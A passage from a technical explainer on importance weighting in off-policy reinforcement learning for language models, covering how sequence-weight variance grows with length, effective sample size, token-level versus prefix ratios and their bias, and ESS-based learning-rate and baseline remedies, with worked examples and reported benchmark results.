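If χ²(h) is the same for every prefix, this still gives exactly (1 + χ²)^T, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. If it varies, the result also depends on which prefixes have the larger divergences. Suppose the first token is A or B as before, and the divergence at the second token is 0.02 after A and 0 after B. The average under μ is still 0.01, but the second moment is 0.5 × 1.21 × 1.02 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.0221, slightly more than the 1.0201 for a divergence of 0.01 after both. Swapping the two divergences gives 1.0181. The variance therefore grows fastest when the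 policies continue to differ after prefixes that π makes more likely than μ does.

Li and Liu (2025) show that, for a response of T tokens, the variance of the gradient estimate with exact sequence weights grows at most in proportion to (1 + χ²_max)^T, where χ²_max is the largest divergence per token. The true variance can be far smaller than this worst-case bound. Suppose the policies agree everywhere except after one particular prefix, where χ² is 1, and 1% of responses reach that prefix. The variance of the weight is then 0.01, but at 1,000 tokens the factor in the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Li and colleagues use a similar rare prefix to prove that the maximum divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the average is small.

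Even when the token ratios are not independent, adding tokens never lowers the variance of the sequence weight. Zhang, Ye and colleagues split the weight into the product of the ratios up to some token and the product of the rest. Given the first product, the second averages 1, so multiplying by it leaves the mean weight unchanged and adds variance wherever the policies differ.

### The log-normal approximation

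The logarithm of the sequence weight is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A sum of many roughly independent terms, none of them dominant, approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a quantity whose logarithm is normal is called log-normal. If log w has variance s², its mean must be −s²/2, because otherwise the average weight would not be 1. This gives

typical (median) weight = e^(−s²/2)

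second moment = e^(s²)

When the differences are small and even, s² is about Tχ². At 1,000 tokens with χ² = 0.01, s² is about 10, which gives a typical weight of 0.0067 and a second moment of 22,000. The exact values are 0.0066 and 21,000. About 95% of weights lie between 0.00001 and 3.3, a range of more than five orders of magnitude. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) also warns that sequence weights can span several orders of magnitude on long agent tasks, but it reports no measurements.

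Some evidence from real training suggests that log w behaves like this. Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a Python tool and responses of up to 8,000 tokens. At each of training steps 50, 100 and 150, the standard deviation of log wₜ grew closely in proportion to √t, so its variance grew in proportion to t, as it would for a sum of independent terms. Their fit covers only the spread of log wₜ and doesn't test whether the far tail is normal, which matters more for the second moment of wₜ.

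The approximation can fail badly when the ratio at one position is occasionally very large. In an earlier example, μ gave a token a probability of 0.001 and π gave it 0.1. If a single other token has the remaining probability, the log-ratio is 4.6 in one of every 1,000 samples on average and −0.10 in the rest, so its variance is only 0.022. The log-normal formula would multiply the second moment by about 1.02 for this position. The true factor is 0.1²/0.001 + 0.9²/0.999, or 10.8, which is about what 240 tokens with χ² = 0.01 would produce together.

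Correlated log-ratios cause a different error. If the update made one style of answer more likely, the ratios in an answer of that style would tend to be above 1 together, and s² would grow faster than the sum of the separate variances.

### Effective sample size

The second moment also determines how much data the weighting costs, as measured by the effective sample size (ESS). Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization*, define ESS for N samples as

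ESS = N / (1 + Var(w)) = N / E_μ[w²]

With independent, identical steps, the effective sample size of N rollouts of T tokens each is N / (1 + χ²)^T. In the two-token example with χ² = 0.01, 1,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 370 when responses are 100 tokens long and about 0.05 when they are 1,000 tokens long.

The true second moment is usually unknown, so the usual estimate uses only the weights in the batch:

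estimated ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

Suppose a batch has eight responses with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 4.5. The weights sum to 8 and their squares sum to 23.48, so the estimated ESS is 64/23.48, or about 2.7. The last response has 56% of the total weight. Without it, the estimated ESS would rise to 3.8, even though the batch would be missing the response that mattered most.

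This estimate always lies between 1 and N, so it cannot match a true value of 0.05. For the 1,000-token batches that contain no response with 550 As, it would be roughly 15. Some training libraries report the estimate as a fraction of the batch, as in Swift's *training inference mismatch* guide, where 1 means that all weights are equal.

The definition goes back to the statistician Augustine Kong in 1992 and applies to self-normalised importance sampling, which divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by N. The result cannot exceed the largest sampled value of f, the quantity being averaged, so its variance is always finite. Self-normalisation adds a bias that shrinks as the batch grows, and it does not recover the missing responses. When one weight is much larger than the rest, the result is close to that response's value of f.

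Metelli and colleagues express the same mathematics through the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. For a number α other than 1,

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × log E_μ[w^α]

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence of π from μ. At α = 2 it is log E_μ[w²], which for a single token is log(1 + χ²). If the steps are independent, the divergence of a response is the sum of its tokens' divergences, so it grows in proportion to length. The second moment is the exponential of the divergence at α = 2, so it grows exponentially with length.

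The Rényi divergence also limits the error of a weighted average. According to Papini (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, if |f| never exceeds M, the variance of the estimated average of f is at most M² × E_μ[w²] / N, or M²/ESS. The method Papini presented, which Metelli and colleagues later extended, uses this bound to decide how far a policy can move on old data. It maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty for the uncertainty from the weights. They tested it on standard control problems, which are far smaller than language-model problems.

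Tong and colleagues apply the bound to responses that several versions of a language model generated in turn. They note that these responses may have a lower Rényi divergence than responses generated entirely by the oldest version.

### The curse of horizon

Researchers met this problem in off-policy evaluation long before they trained language models with reinforcement learning. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform using only records of decisions made under an old one. This matters in medicine or education, where trying out a bad policy could harm people. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the problem the "curse of horizon", by analogy with the "curse of dimensionality". They noted that self-normalisation often reduces the variance but cannot in general remove its exponential dependence on the horizon, which is the number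 of steps.

Their example is an agent on a circle of states that moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the new one moves anticlockwise with probability 0.6. The ratio at each step is then either 0.67 or 1.5, and each step multiplies the second moment of the product of the ratios by 1.17. After 100 steps it is about 5 million. But by symmetry both policies spend the same share of their time in every state, so the average reward per step can be estimated by weighting each step by its own ratio alone. The variance of that weight does not depend on the horizon.

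Liu, Tang and colleagues generalised this by estimating how often each policy visits each state, which was meant to avoid multiplying ratios along a path. Their method works because different paths can lead to the same state. For a language model, the state is the prefix, which contains every earlier token, so only one path leads to it. The ratio of the two policies' chances of reaching a prefix is therefore exactly the product of the token ratios before it, and the method would not avoid that product.

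*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of an importance-sampling estimator that uses the full product of per-step ratios is exponentially large in the horizon. The conditions include that the states and actions settle into a stable long-run pattern under the old policy, and that the average divergence between the policies in that pattern is above zero. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because a growing text never returns to an earlier prefix. Whether the variance of a sequence weight grows exponentially depends on whether the divergence keeps accumulating at a steady rate.

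### From the weight to the gradient

Training needs a good estimate of the gradient, and the variance of the weight is only part of that estimate's variance. With exact weights, each response contributes

w × A × ∇log π(y | x)

where A is the advantage. The last factor is called the score. ESS takes no account of A or the score. In GRPO, if all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, even a weight of a million adds nothing to the gradient.

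In other cases, the second moment of the weights understates the effect on the gradient. In the example with χ² = 0.01, if a single adjustable parameter z controls the probability of A at every position, the score of a response is the number of As minus 0.55T. We assume that every advantage is either +1 or −1. When the responses are sampled from π, the mean squared contribution to the gradient is 0.55 × 0.45 × T, which is 247.5 at 1,000 tokens and grows only in proportion to length. When they are sampled from μ and given their exact weights, it is about 55 million at the same length. This is an increase by a factor of about 220,000, whereas the second moment of the weight is only 21,000. The increase is larger because the responses with the largest weights have the most As, and therefore very large scores.

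Because of such correlations, a weight with less variance doesn't always give a better estimate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill built two-step decision problems with a reward at each step. They compared weighting each reward by the full product of ratios with weighting it only by the ratios up to that step. In one problem, the shorter products reduced the variance of the estimated total reward from 0.5424 to 0.4528. In another, they raised it from 0.12 to 0.2448, because the errors in the two weighted rewards no longer offset each other.

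The gradient can also become unstable without policy lag. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with up to five rounds of tool use, making one update per batch. Several methods still collapsed, each just as the size of the gradient suddenly rose. The researchers treat this as a problem to solve with better baselines. Training–inference mismatch may still have been present, so the result doesn't rule out every off-policy effect.

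### Uncertain tokens matter more than length

The exponential formula assumes that every token adds a similar amount of divergence, but many tokens in a response are almost certain, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. For a choice between two tokens,

χ² = (π(A) − μ(A))² / (μ(A) × μ(B))

The table shows the effect of increasing z by about 0.2 from three starting points, where π(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as before.

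| μ(A) | π(A) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.9918 | 0.00033 |
| 0.999 | 0.99918 | 0.000033 |

The same change in z produces about 300 times less divergence at the most certain token than at the least certain one. If 100 tokens of a 1,000-token response are even choices and the other 900 are like the one in the last row, the second moment is about 2.8, compared with 21,000 if all 1,000 were even choices. Doubling the number of near-certain tokens would raise the 2.8 only to about 2.9. The number of uncertain tokens therefore predicts the variance better than the length of the response does.

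Text that the model did not write adds nothing to the variance. In a task with tools, a response also includes the tools' output, such as the result of running a program. Li shows that the probability of this output appears in both the numerator and denominator of the weight and cancels. A response with 50,000 tokens of tool output and 2,000 tokens from the model therefore has only 2,000 ratios in its product.

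Near-certain tokens add little variance only if the change in z is small. A switch to a different expert in an MoE model can cause a much larger change, like the rise in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 that multiplied the second moment by 10.8. A few such positions can increase the variance more than thousands of ordinary tokens do.

The run with Qwen3-4B gives a rough idea of the total in practice. Zhang, Ye and colleagues counted how often the product of the ratios up to a token fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. It almost never did early in a response, but the share rose to as much as 20% for late tokens. Under the log-normal approximation, 20% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the log weight and a second moment of about 1.4 for the weight. Even near 8,000 tokens, the second moment is far below the thousands in the worked example. This estimate may be too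 low, though. They define μ as the previous version of the model, and if the training software recomputed that version's probabilities, the ratios leave out the training–inference mismatch.

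## What is lost when each token is corrected on its own?

PPO and GRPO keep the variance low by never multiplying token ratios together. Without clipping, their gradient weights each token's term by that token's ratio alone:

g_tok = E_μ[ R(y) Σₜ ρₜ ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ) ]

The exact gradient uses the full sequence weight w wherever g_tok uses ρₜ. So g_tok is the gradient of a different objective, and sampling more rollouts doesn't remove the difference.

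### What a token ratio corrects

The average of R(y)ρₜ under μ is the expected reward when μ generates the tokens before position t, π generates token t, and μ generates the rest. The ratio therefore corrects the distribution of token t, but not of the tokens before or after it.

The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* distinguishes three mismatches, of which the per-token ratio removes only the first. The action mismatch is that the token was sampled from μ rather than π. The state mismatch is that the prefix before the token also came from μ. The value mismatch is that the final reward depends on how μ continued after the token, although π would continue differently.

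Both remaining mismatches can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a response has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. The reward is 1 for AC, 2 for BD, and 0 for the other two responses. Under μ, every token has probability 0.5. Under π, A now has probability 0.9, and C has probability 0.9 after either first token.

The gradient for the second token depends on how often each prefix is sampled. Half of μ's responses begin with B, after which D earns 2, so the token-level gradient lowers the probability of C. But π begins with A nine times out of ten, and raising the probability of C by 0.01 would raise π's expected reward by 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.007.

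The average reward that follows the first token depends on which policy samples the continuation. Under μ, A leads to an average reward of 0.5 and B to 1, so the token-level gradient lowers the probability of A. But under π, A leads to 0.9 and B to 0.2.

One update rarely moves a single token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. But a prefix's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so six tokens with ratios of 1.1 make the prefix 1.77 times as likely.

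### The surrogate objective

Since ∇ρₜ = ρₜ ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ), the token-level gradient is exactly the gradient of

L(π) = E_μ[ R(y) Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) ]

Subtracting 1 from each ratio doesn't affect the gradient and makes L zero when π equals μ. L is called a surrogate objective because training maximises it in place of the true one. It sums, over all positions, the reward gained by sampling only that position's token from π and the rest from μ.

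The true gain is J(π) − J(μ) = E_μ[ R(y) (w − 1) ]. To compare the two, write each ratio as ρₜ = 1 + dₜ and multiply out the sequence weight:

w = 1 + Σₜ dₜ + Σ_{s<t} d_s dₜ + …

The surrogate keeps the individual dₜ terms and drops every product of two or more of them. Halving every dₜ halves the individual terms but reduces the products of two to a quarter, so the dropped terms become negligible when π is close to μ. At π = μ, the gradients of L and J are equal. Zheng and colleagues use this argument to justify token-level training as a first-order approximation to the true objective.

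The approximation is harder to satisfy for longer responses because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. A 20-token response has 190 pairs, and a 1,000-token response has 499,500.

Han and Hu describe the same approximation geometrically. The true objective multiplies together T of π's token probabilities, while each term of the surrogate contains only one, so the surrogate is linear in the policy, like a tangent to the true objective at μ. They trace the surrogate to work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002.

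### A reward that depends on every token

Suppose a response earns 1 only if all T of its tokens are "a". The behaviour policy gives "a" a probability of 0.5 at every position, and the target policy gives it p = 0.55. The expected reward is p^T, and its derivative with respect to p is

T × p^(T−1)

In the surrogate, only the all-"a" response earns anything. μ generates it with probability 0.5^T, and each of its T ratios is p/0.5. Up to a constant, the surrogate is T × 0.5^T × p/0.5, with the derivative

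T × 0.5^(T−1)

The token-level gradient is therefore too small by a factor of (p/0.5)^(T−1), or 1.1^(T−1).

| Tokens | Factor at p = 0.55 | Factor at p = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 21,000 |

The gradient still points in the right direction, and with a single prompt a higher learning rate would make up for its being too small. A higher learning rate can't correct a batch of prompts, because the size of the error differs between them. If the rewarded response had been all "b", which π now makes less likely, the token-level gradient at 20 tokens would be 7.4 times too large. Token-level weighting thus gives too little influence to responses that π has made more likely and too much to those it has made less likely.

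This reward is an extreme case. If the reward were the share of tokens that are "a", the expected reward would be p, the surrogate would be p − 0.5, and the token-level gradient would be exact at any length. The bias comes entirely from how the reward depends on tokens in combination. A mathematics problem with a checked final answer falls between these cases, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it but many wording choices make no difference.

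### How large the error can be

Several theorems bound the error |J(π) − J(μ) − L(π)| for rewards between 0 and 1. If L(π) is larger than the bound, π must be better than μ. The expected rewards of two policies cannot differ by more than 1, so researchers call a bound above 1 vacuous.

The classical bound is T(T − 1)K, where T is the response length in tokens and K is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' token probabilities after any prefix. The bound grows roughly with the square of the length because the difference between the prefixes that π and μ reach can grow in proportion to the position t, and this difference is summed over all positions. For 4,096 tokens and K = 0.0001, *Trust Region Masking* (Li and colleagues) gives a bound of 1,677. At that K, the bound stays below 1 only for responses of up to 100 tokens.

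They derive tighter bounds. Some of these use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The values below are for the same 4,096 tokens and the same K.

| Bound | Grows with | What it requires besides K | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | Nothing | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | T^1.5 | Nothing | 35 |
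| Mixed, KL version | T | KL divergence of whole responses (0.01) | 8.2 |
| Mixed, total-variation version | T | Largest distance for a token (0.005) and distance for whole responses (0.05), in place of K | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | Depends on the data | Average distance at each position and largest distance for a token (0.005) | At most 24.7 |

The Pinsker-Marginal bound uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence between prefixes grows at most in proportion to t, so the total variation distance grows at most in proportion to √t. At K = 0.0001, the Pinsker-Marginal bound stays below 1 up to about 380 tokens.

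The Mixed bounds use one distance, measured over the whole response, at every position. They are lower here because the example assumes the policies agree at most tokens. If the policies differed by K at every token, the KL divergence of a response would be about 0.41 instead of 0.01, and the KL version of the bound would be 52. The Adaptive bound is also lower when the differences are concentrated at a few positions.

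Even the lowest bound in the example from *Trust Region Masking* is four times the largest possible reward, although the paper describes its guarantees as non-vacuous. Measured mismatches can also be larger than the example assumes. At the average mismatch that Ma and colleagues estimated for a dense model, the Pinsker-Marginal bound for 10,000 tokens would be about 640, even if no prefix exceeded that average. A single prefix at which the software switches experts can raise K far above the average. *Trust Region Masking* proposes discarding whole responses that contain such a prefix.

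The chi-squared divergence gives a bound that connects this error to the variance of the exact weight. Let eₜ be the error of the linear approximation after t tokens, which is wₜ − 1 minus the sum of the first t deviations. Token t adds (wₜ₋₁ − 1)dₜ to it. Since dₜ averages 0 after any prefix, the mean squares of these additions simply add up. If χ² never exceeds c after any prefix, the total is at most

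E_μ[e_T²] ≤ (1 + c)^T − 1 − Tc

and the error in expected reward is at most the square root of this. For 4,096 tokens and c = 0.0002, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.0001 when all ratios are close to 1, the limit is 0.67. It passes 1 when Tc reaches about 1.15. The surrogate therefore has a guarantee in roughly the range where the exact weight still has a modest variance, and loses it where the exact weight becomes unusable. The assumption is stricter than a limit on K, because one token that is rare under μ can make χ² large while the KL divergence stays small.

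All these bounds limit the absolute error in expected reward. In the all-"a" example at 20 tokens, π's average reward is only 0.0000064, so the absolute error is tiny even though the gradient is six times too small. On hard problems that the model rarely solves, a small bound therefore doesn't rule out a large relative error in the gradient.

A bound by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, applies to the gradient itself and assumes no limit on the divergence. For any single response, the contributions with the exact weight and with token ratios differ by at most

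|A| × (e^D − 1) × Σₜ ‖∇log π(yₜ | hₜ)‖

where A is the advantage and D is the sum of the absolute log-ratios, Σₜ |log ρₜ|. The bound is nearly exact for the all-"a" response at 20 tokens. The exact weight is 6.73 and the token ratio is 1.1, a difference of 5.63, and e^D − 1 is 5.73.

For most responses the bound is much looser, because ratios above and below 1 cancel in the sequence weight but not in D. Once D exceeds 0.69, the bound allows an error as large as the unweighted gradient could be. If every ratio is 1% away from 1, D reaches 0.69 at about 70 tokens, and at 1,000 tokens e^D is about 22,000.

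The theorem also compares contributions from one response, not their averages, so it doesn't measure bias. When the reward is the share of "a" tokens, the bias is zero, but the contributions from individual responses can still differ greatly because the exact weight is so noisy. The paper attributes unstable off-policy training to the exponential term, but that term is part of an upper limit, which errors may not reach. The paper's method replaces some ratios with 1 to reduce D.

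### Multiplying ratios only up to the current token

Between the single ratio and the full product lies the prefix ratio wₜ = ρ₁ × … × ρₜ. It corrects for the chance of reaching the prefix as well as for the choice of token. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that it gives the exact gradient:

∇J = E_μ[ Σₜ wₜ A^π(hₜ, yₜ) ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ) ]

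Here A^π is the advantage of token t when π generates the rest of the response. We can leave out the later ratios because the advantage and the gradient term depend only on tokens up to t. Given those tokens, the product of the later ratios averages 1, so including it would only add noise. Reinforcement learning researchers have used this idea, called per-decision importance sampling, since 2000.

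The argument needs A^π, which nobody observes. Training instead uses the final reward of a response that μ completed, and that reward depends on the later tokens. With this reward, prefix ratios remove the state mismatch but leave the value mismatch. In the all-"a" example at 20 tokens, the gradient with prefix ratios is still too small by a factor of 2.1, compared with 6.1 for single ratios. Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove that prefix ratios are unbiased for a token-level advantage, but in their experiments every token gets the same advantage from the final reward, so the proof doesn't cover the method they tested.

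They also calculate the saving in variance. If χ² is the same everywhere and the ratios are independent, the variance of the full weight divided by that of the prefix ratio is

((1 + χ²)^T − 1) / ((1 + χ²)^t − 1)

When the policies are very close, this is about T/t, so the variance at token 100 of 1,000 is a tenth of the full weight's. When they are further apart, the saving grows exponentially with the number of tokens left. For 1,000 tokens and χ² = 0.01, the values are:

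| Position t | Variance of the prefix ratio | Reduction compared with the full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 12,000 times |
| 500 | 144 | 146 times |
| 900 | 7,700 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | None |

There is almost no saving on the last tokens, whose ratios are the noisiest. The effect on the gradient follows from the earlier example, in which one parameter controls every token, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and every advantage is +1 or −1. The next table compares the noise in that example with the bias in the all-"a" example.

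| Weight on token t | Share of the true gradient (all-"a", 20 tokens) | Mean squared contribution of a response (1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ratio | 0.16 | 245 |
| Ratios up to t | 0.47 | 510,000 |
| Full sequence weight | 1 | 55 million |

Prefix ratios have about one hundredth the noise of exact weights, but still about 2,000 times the noise of single ratios. Every practical method therefore limits or replaces prefix ratios.

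Zhang, Ye and colleagues clip wₜ in a method called CTPO. The limits on log wₜ widen with √t to match its growing spread, so wₜ can range from about 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token, 0.45 to 4.9 at token 1,000 and 0.11 to 87 at token 8,000. They compared CTPO with GRPO and with GSPO, which gives every token in a response the geometric mean of that response's token ratios. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions, with a Python tool available.

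| Model | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6% | 55.5% | 58.8% |

Much of the gain on the larger model seems to come from the clipping rule. With prefix ratios and a fixed range, that model scored 55.7%, about the same as GSPO. The widening range added 3.1 points, and about three quarters of that came from one competition, the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On another, HMMT 2025, GRPO scored 51.5% and CTPO 48.0%.

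Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, begin with a related identity that uses the advantage under μ:

J(π) − J(μ) = E_μ[ Σₜ wₜ A^μ(hₜ, yₜ) ]

The objective that weights each token by the prefix ratio wₜ gives the true improvement exactly, without a surrogate. Its gradient runs through every ratio in the prefix, but the training method lets the gradient pass only through the current token. The training method also replaces wₜ with its t-th root to prevent sudden jumps in the gradient on long responses.

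Because EPIC takes a root of the prefix ratio, it gives almost equal weight to all the tokens it keeps beyond the first few, and uses the ratio mainly to decide which tokens to drop. For example, if the generated tokens had a typical probability of 0.8, EPIC's limits on the prefix ratio at token 1,000 are about 0.25 and 5.1. After taking the thousandth root, these become 0.9986 and 1.0016.

It worked well in a demanding test, in which Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with eight updates per batch and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The best checkpoints had the following scores, averaged over three runs and four mathematics benchmarks.

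| Method | Ratio used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | 28.7% |
| GSPO | Whole response, geometric mean | 32.8% |
| CTPO | Prefix, product | 34.0% |
| DAPO (a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit) | Token | 35.5% |
| EPIC | Prefix, geometric mean | 39.3% |

CTPO, the only method here that multiplies the ratios without taking a root, scored below a token-level method. The competing methods all kept their published clipping settings, which may not suit this model. In a separate comparison, raising GRPO's upper limit alone brought its score to 34.0%, so changing a setting can matter as much as the choice of ratio. Also making the training software reuse recorded expert choices raised GRPO's score to between 36% and 37%, close to EPIC's 38.1% in the same comparison.

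Lei and colleagues' method, MinPRO, also avoids the product. It multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it, so that tokens after an unlikely step count for less. They report higher peak accuracy than with GRPO, GSPO and two other methods on three Qwen3 models. But the smallest ratio can't capture gradual drift. In the all-"a" example, it stays at 1.1 while the true prefix ratio rises to 6.1 by the 19th token. It also can never rise as the response gets longer, which tends to reduce the weight of later tokens.

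One set of experiments gives mixed evidence that per-token ratios cause instability. When the use of each batch was delayed by two training steps, GRPO, which uses per-token ratios, earned much lower rewards that also swung widely. The same happened to GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response. A third method, which uses per-token ratios, collapsed even without the delay.

### The case for the surrogate

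Supporters of the token-level surrogate accept that it is biased but argue that training keeps the policies close enough for the bias to be small. One blogger who compared sequence-level and token-level sampling at first preferred the sequence-level view, then changed sides for this reason. PPO-style methods were built to improve a policy in small steps, each using a surrogate that is accurate near the current policy. On this view, a large difference between π and μ is a fault that should be corrected by using fresher data or reducing the training–inference mismatch.

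Zheng and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. They ran inference in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit precision to make the mismatch large. With one update per batch, the ratios corrected only for this mismatch. Plain policy gradients with token ratios capped at 5 were the most stable and gave the best scores. Without the ratios, training soon collapsed.

Dividing each response's gradient by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. The lower scores were expected, because the division makes the gradient differ from the true gradient even when π equals μ. Each token in a 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. GRPO as usually written is therefore not quite the surrogate that the first-order argument supports.

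With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless the researchers both clipped the ratios and fixed the choice of experts. They interpret both measures as ways of keeping the approximation valid. This interpretation fits less well with the result for one update per batch, where reusing the inference software's expert choices reduced the mismatch but didn't improve the scores, perhaps because it also changes the policy being trained. These runs show that the token ratio is needed, but none of them used prefix ratios or sequence weights, so they don't show how much is lost by omitting the prefix correction.

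Developers of large models have not settled the question either. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip token ratios with GRPO, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO.

Han and Hu point out that the surrogate's guarantee is limited even when the error is small. It compares the updated model with μ, the policy that the inference software runs, not with the current model in the training software. Suppose the current model would earn an average of 0.60 in the training software but 0.57 in the inference software. An update that brings the training-software average to 0.58 satisfies the guarantee but makes the model worse. Because the guarantee can't rule out a loss as large as the gap between the two programs, Han and Hu propose bringing them closer together.

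## What happens in a training run when a few responses carry most of the weight?

The sequence weight is exact but noisy, and most developers avoid it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Stable Asynchrony*, capping each weight at 8. They found that the effective sample size (ESS) fell before training collapsed, though it is less certain that the fall caused the collapses. They then kept asynchronous training stable by combining a learning rate that shrinks as ESS falls with a baseline that minimises the variance of weighted gradients.

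### A collapse at a policy lag of 10

The main diagnostic run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a dense model, on MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers. Each update used 512 responses of up to 2,048 tokens, 16 for each of 32 prompts. The run used PipelineRL with a maximum policy lag of 10, with four H100 GPUs generating responses and four training the model. Huang and colleagues chose the cap of 8 because it delayed collapse longer than any other capping or masking rule they tried.

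They logged the ESS as a share of the batch (the ESS ratio), the KL divergence between the policy that generated the responses and the current one, the training reward, and the accuracy on 500 held-out problems, known as MATH-500. The run failed in this order:

1. The ESS ratio declined and then collapsed.
2. The KL divergence between the two policies spiked.
3. Reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

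The same pattern appeared with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero within about 50 updates. Runs that stayed stable kept a high ESS ratio.

The cap did not prevent this because it limits the size of a weight, not its share of the total. Suppose 511 of the 512 weights are 0.0066, the typical value in the earlier example at 1,000 tokens, and the last is capped at 8. That one response still has 70% of the total weight, and the ESS is about 2.

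### How one response can disturb the next batches

The gradient from a single response reflects its particular wording as well as whatever made the answer right or wrong. Averaging over many responses cancels most of the effect of wording. If the weights and gradients are only weakly related, the variance of the weighted average is roughly the variance for one response divided by the ESS. With 512 responses and an ESS of 5, the gradient estimate therefore has about ten times the standard deviation it would have with equal weights.

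The update then mostly follows the dominant response. If its advantage is positive, the model becomes more likely to repeat the response's wording, whether or not that wording helped. For most other prompts, this change is close to random. All these runs used gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit but doesn't change its direction.

A random step also makes the next batches more off-policy. The responses waiting in the buffer came from earlier versions of the model, so their ratios spread further from 1. This lowers the ESS again and makes the next gradient noisier. With a lag of 10, one random step can affect the next ten batches.

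Under the log-normal approximation, the ESS ratio is e^(−s²), where s² is the variance of the log weight. Suppose each ordinary update adds 0.02 to s². At a lag of 10, s² is 0.2 and the ESS ratio is 82%. If one of the ten updates changes the log-probabilities five times as much as usual, it adds 0.5 instead of 0.02, which raises s² to 0.68 and lowers the ratio to 51%. The ratio stays low until the responses generated before that update have left the system.

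The feedback loop is an explanation that fits the order of events, but Huang and colleagues did not observe it directly or measure how random the steps were.

### Smaller steps when the ESS falls

Their method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), keeps the cap of 8 and adds two remedies. One adjusts the learning rate at every update. A common rule of thumb for AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, is that the learning rate can grow with the square root of the batch size, because larger batches give less noisy gradients. VCPO replaces the batch size with the ESS:

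learning rate = η × √(ρ_off / ρ_on)

Here η is the normal learning rate (10⁻⁶ in these runs) and ρ_off is the ESS ratio of the current batch. ρ_on is the ESS ratio for on-policy data, usually measured at the first update. When ρ_on = 1, a ρ_off of 0.25 halves the learning rate, and a ρ_off of 0.01 cuts it to a tenth.

The on-policy reference allows for training–inference mismatch. Huang and colleagues set it to 1.0 for MATH and Countdown, but to 0.55 for a task with tools and responses of up to 12,288 tokens. In that task, a batch of 2,048 responses therefore had an effective sample size of only about 1,100, even before any policy lag.

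VCPO calculates the ESS from the uncapped weights but the gradient from the capped ones. If 511 responses in a batch of 512 have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 500, the uncapped ESS is about 4, and VCPO cuts the learning rate by 91%. After capping, however, the high-weight response has only 1.5% of the total weight, and the ESS is 468. VCPO can therefore slow training because the policies have diverged, even when no response dominates the gradient.

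### The off-policy optimal baseline

The other remedy changes the baseline. Write g for the score ∇log π(y | x) and ‖g‖ for its length. With baseline b, a response contributes w(R − b)g to the gradient. Subtracting b doesn't change the average contribution, because

E_μ[w g] = E_π[g] = 0

The variance is therefore smallest when the mean squared length of the contribution is smallest:

M(b) = E_μ[ w² (R − b)² ‖g‖² ]

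This is a quadratic function of b with a single minimum, where its derivative is zero:

−2 E_μ[ w² (R − b) ‖g‖² ] = 0

Solving for b gives the off-policy optimal baseline:

b* = E_μ[ w² ‖g‖² R ] / E_μ[ w² ‖g‖² ]

The baseline b* is an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to w²‖g‖². In practice, the software replaces both expectations with sums over the batch. On-policy, every importance weight w is 1, and b* is the average reward weighted by squared gradient length, a baseline long known in reinforcement learning. If the gradients are also equally long, b* is the mean reward, as in GRPO.

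Suppose a batch has four responses with equally long gradients, and only the one with the largest weight is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and b* is 16/16.75, or about 0.955.

| Response | Weight | Reward | w(R − b) with the mean reward | w(R − b) with b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
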